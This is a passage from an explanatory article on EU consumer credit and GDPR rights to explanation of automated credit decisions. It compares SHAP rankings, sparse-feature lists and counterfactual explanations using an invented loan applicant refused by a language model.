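Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, reproduced by Lawplayer, applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision, give her own view, and request a review. These rights also apply when the assessment is only partly automated, so a bank can't avoid them by having an officer approve the model's recommendation.

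The directive also limits what information a lender may consider. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the assessment must use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, or information from social networks. A faithful explanation could reveal that the lender broke these rules, which would give the consumer a much stronger argument than simply disagreeing with the score.

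Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* (2023), member states had to pass the necessary laws by November 20, 2025 and apply them from November 20, 2026. CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* reports that the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 states for failing to notify it of full implementation. France was among them, although Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France as having fully implemented the directive. In October 2026 the Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its law, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

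The rules took effect on schedule, but Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reported two days later that implementation still varied between countries. A directive binds states, so a consumer generally can't enforce it directly against a private bank. If her country hasn't implemented the directive, she has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

The directive protects consumers, so it doesn't cover a decorator who borrows to buy a van for her business. Mortgages come under separate rules. Once Article 86 takes effect, it will probably matter most for both kinds of loan when an officer makes the decision and the GDPR right doesn't apply.

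The GDPR itself may change, because the digital reform package that the Commission presented in November 2025 also covers it, according to the law firm DORDA (2026). But only the AI Act part has become law. The security consultancy usd expects agreement on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). In early December 2026, Articles 15 and 22 therefore still applied as the Court had interpreted them.

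### Three answers to one applicant

Suppose the self-employed decorator from the US example applies to an EU bank for a personal loan of €15,000. The same language model refuses her without human involvement, with a margin of 2.0 in favour of "decline". She asks why. The bank has run the model on edited versions of her file, with these invented results:

| Change to the file | Margin for "decline" | Result |
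|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | Refused |
| Steady deposits | 1.92 | Refused |
| An employer instead of clients | 0.96 | Refused |
| An employer, and no overdrafts | 0.46 | Refused |
| A loan of €8,000 instead of €15,000 | −0.20 | Accepted |

#### A SHAP ranking

The bank could divide the file into passages, run SHAP and write, "Your list of deposits counted most against you, then your overdraft notices." This tells the decorator, in terms she can understand, which of her data mattered. It doesn't tell her how they led to a refusal. Dun & Bradstreet's answer had a similar gap, since CK learned that several kinds of data had equal weight but not how they produced her score.

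The list of deposits counted against the decorator because it showed payments from clients and none from an employer. Steadier deposits would have made almost no difference. But she would probably assume that the bank disliked the ups and downs, and reply that she earns enough on average. The ranking may therefore lead her to contest the wrong point, even if it accurately shows which passage mattered when her file is compared with the bank's chosen reference file.

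#### A list of sparse features

The bank could instead send her the list "irregular income 1.2, overdrafts 0.5, polite tone −0.1, unexplained 0.4". Apart from the numbers, this reads more like a set of reasons than the SHAP ranking does, and she might well find it more convincing. But it is less faithful than the ranking, because the feature labelled "irregular income" responds mainly to self-employment. The bank could correct the label, but it would know the label was wrong only from the edited files.

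Sending the applicant more detail would not help. A full list of active features, or an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes, would come close to the step-by-step description that the Court rejected. It would be unreadable to the applicant and would still omit part of the procedure.

The decorator could still obtain feature activity by requesting her personal data. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU noted that personal data include data that a company generates about someone. If the bank stores "irregular income: 3.0" in her file, she can probably request a copy and ask the bank to correct it. A bank that logs thousands of features for each applicant should expect such requests and know which labels it can defend.

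#### A counterfactual

To find a counterfactual, the bank searches for the smallest change to the file that would reverse the decision:

find the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) for which the model accepts x′

Here x is the original file, x′ is an edited version, and d measures how different they are. Software can try many combinations of values in a table of input variables, but if the file is text, somebody has to write the edits or have a language model propose them, and then run the lending model on each.

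The bank has to choose d, much as it has to choose a reference population for SHAP. It must judge whether taking €7,000 off a loan is a smaller change than removing two overdrafts, since no formula can determine this. It also has to exclude edits that make no sense, such as giving the decorator an employer but leaving payments from 20 clients in the file.

In this case the bank could write, "We would have accepted an application for €8,000." This answer is the easiest to understand, and it is faithful to the model because the bank has run the model with that amount. It may also be the most useful answer for someone who mainly wants money.

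But the counterfactual gives her almost nothing to contest, because it doesn't reveal that the model penalises self-employment, a penalty that accounts for about half of the margin. A bank that wanted to hide this could use the loan amount as its counterfactual every time, and each letter would be true. A single counterfactual can therefore meet the Court's demand for clarity without explaining the principles that the bank actually applied.

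The Court's own wording points to a better answer. It referred to "the extent to which" a variation would have changed the result, and the bank can describe that extent even for changes that would not have reversed the decision. It could write:

"We assessed your application automatically, using your bank statements and covering note. Being self-employed counted most against you. With an employer and the same deposits, your result would have been much better, though we would still have refused. Your overdrafts also counted against you. Steadier deposits would have made little difference. We would have accepted an application for €8,000."

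The decorator can now argue that a lender should look at her income and expenses, not at who pays her. If the consumer credit rules apply in her country, she can add that they require an assessment based on her financial circumstances. She can also point out that an overdraft was a bank error. This answer fits the purpose the Court gave for the right better than the other answers do, although no court has yet ruled on this kind of explanation for a language model.

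The hybrid design makes the task easier. On the invented scorecard, the decorator had 39 points and needed 60. If her deposits and overdrafts had each earned the average points of applicants who only just passed, she would have gained 12 points for deposits and 9 for overdrafts, reaching exactly 60. The bank could give her these figures, and the counterfactual would use the same facts as the main reasons for refusal.

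### Sparse features as evidence

The letter doesn't mention sparse features, but they may have helped the bank write it. The "irregular income" feature gave the bank a reason to edit the file's deposits and employment separately, and those edits revealed the effect of self-employment. Without the feature, the bank might have stopped at the SHAP ranking and attributed the decision to the deposits.

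If the decorator goes to court and the bank claims a trade secret, the judge can see the technical evidence even if the decorator can't. The bank should present the edited files first, because an expert can rerun them on the same model and get the same margins. Interventions such as switching off the feature can add support. If the margin then falls by about as much as it does when the file is edited to give her an employer, two different tests support the same cause. The bank's case should not depend on the feature, which might not reappear if training is repeated with another seed.

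The expert should also ask about the 0.4 that no feature explains. It is larger than the effect of steady deposits, which the letter mentions, so the judge may want to know what else the bank tested before it told the decorator that self-employment counted most. The answer will be stronger if the bank chose its edits by a rule it set before the dispute.

Sparse features are of little use for showing that something did *not* affect the decision, because they can miss things that did. Suppose the decorator was born in Romania and suspects that this counted against her. To show that it didn't, the bank would have to change her place of birth and any other clues to it in the file, run the model again, and show the judge that the margin stayed the same.
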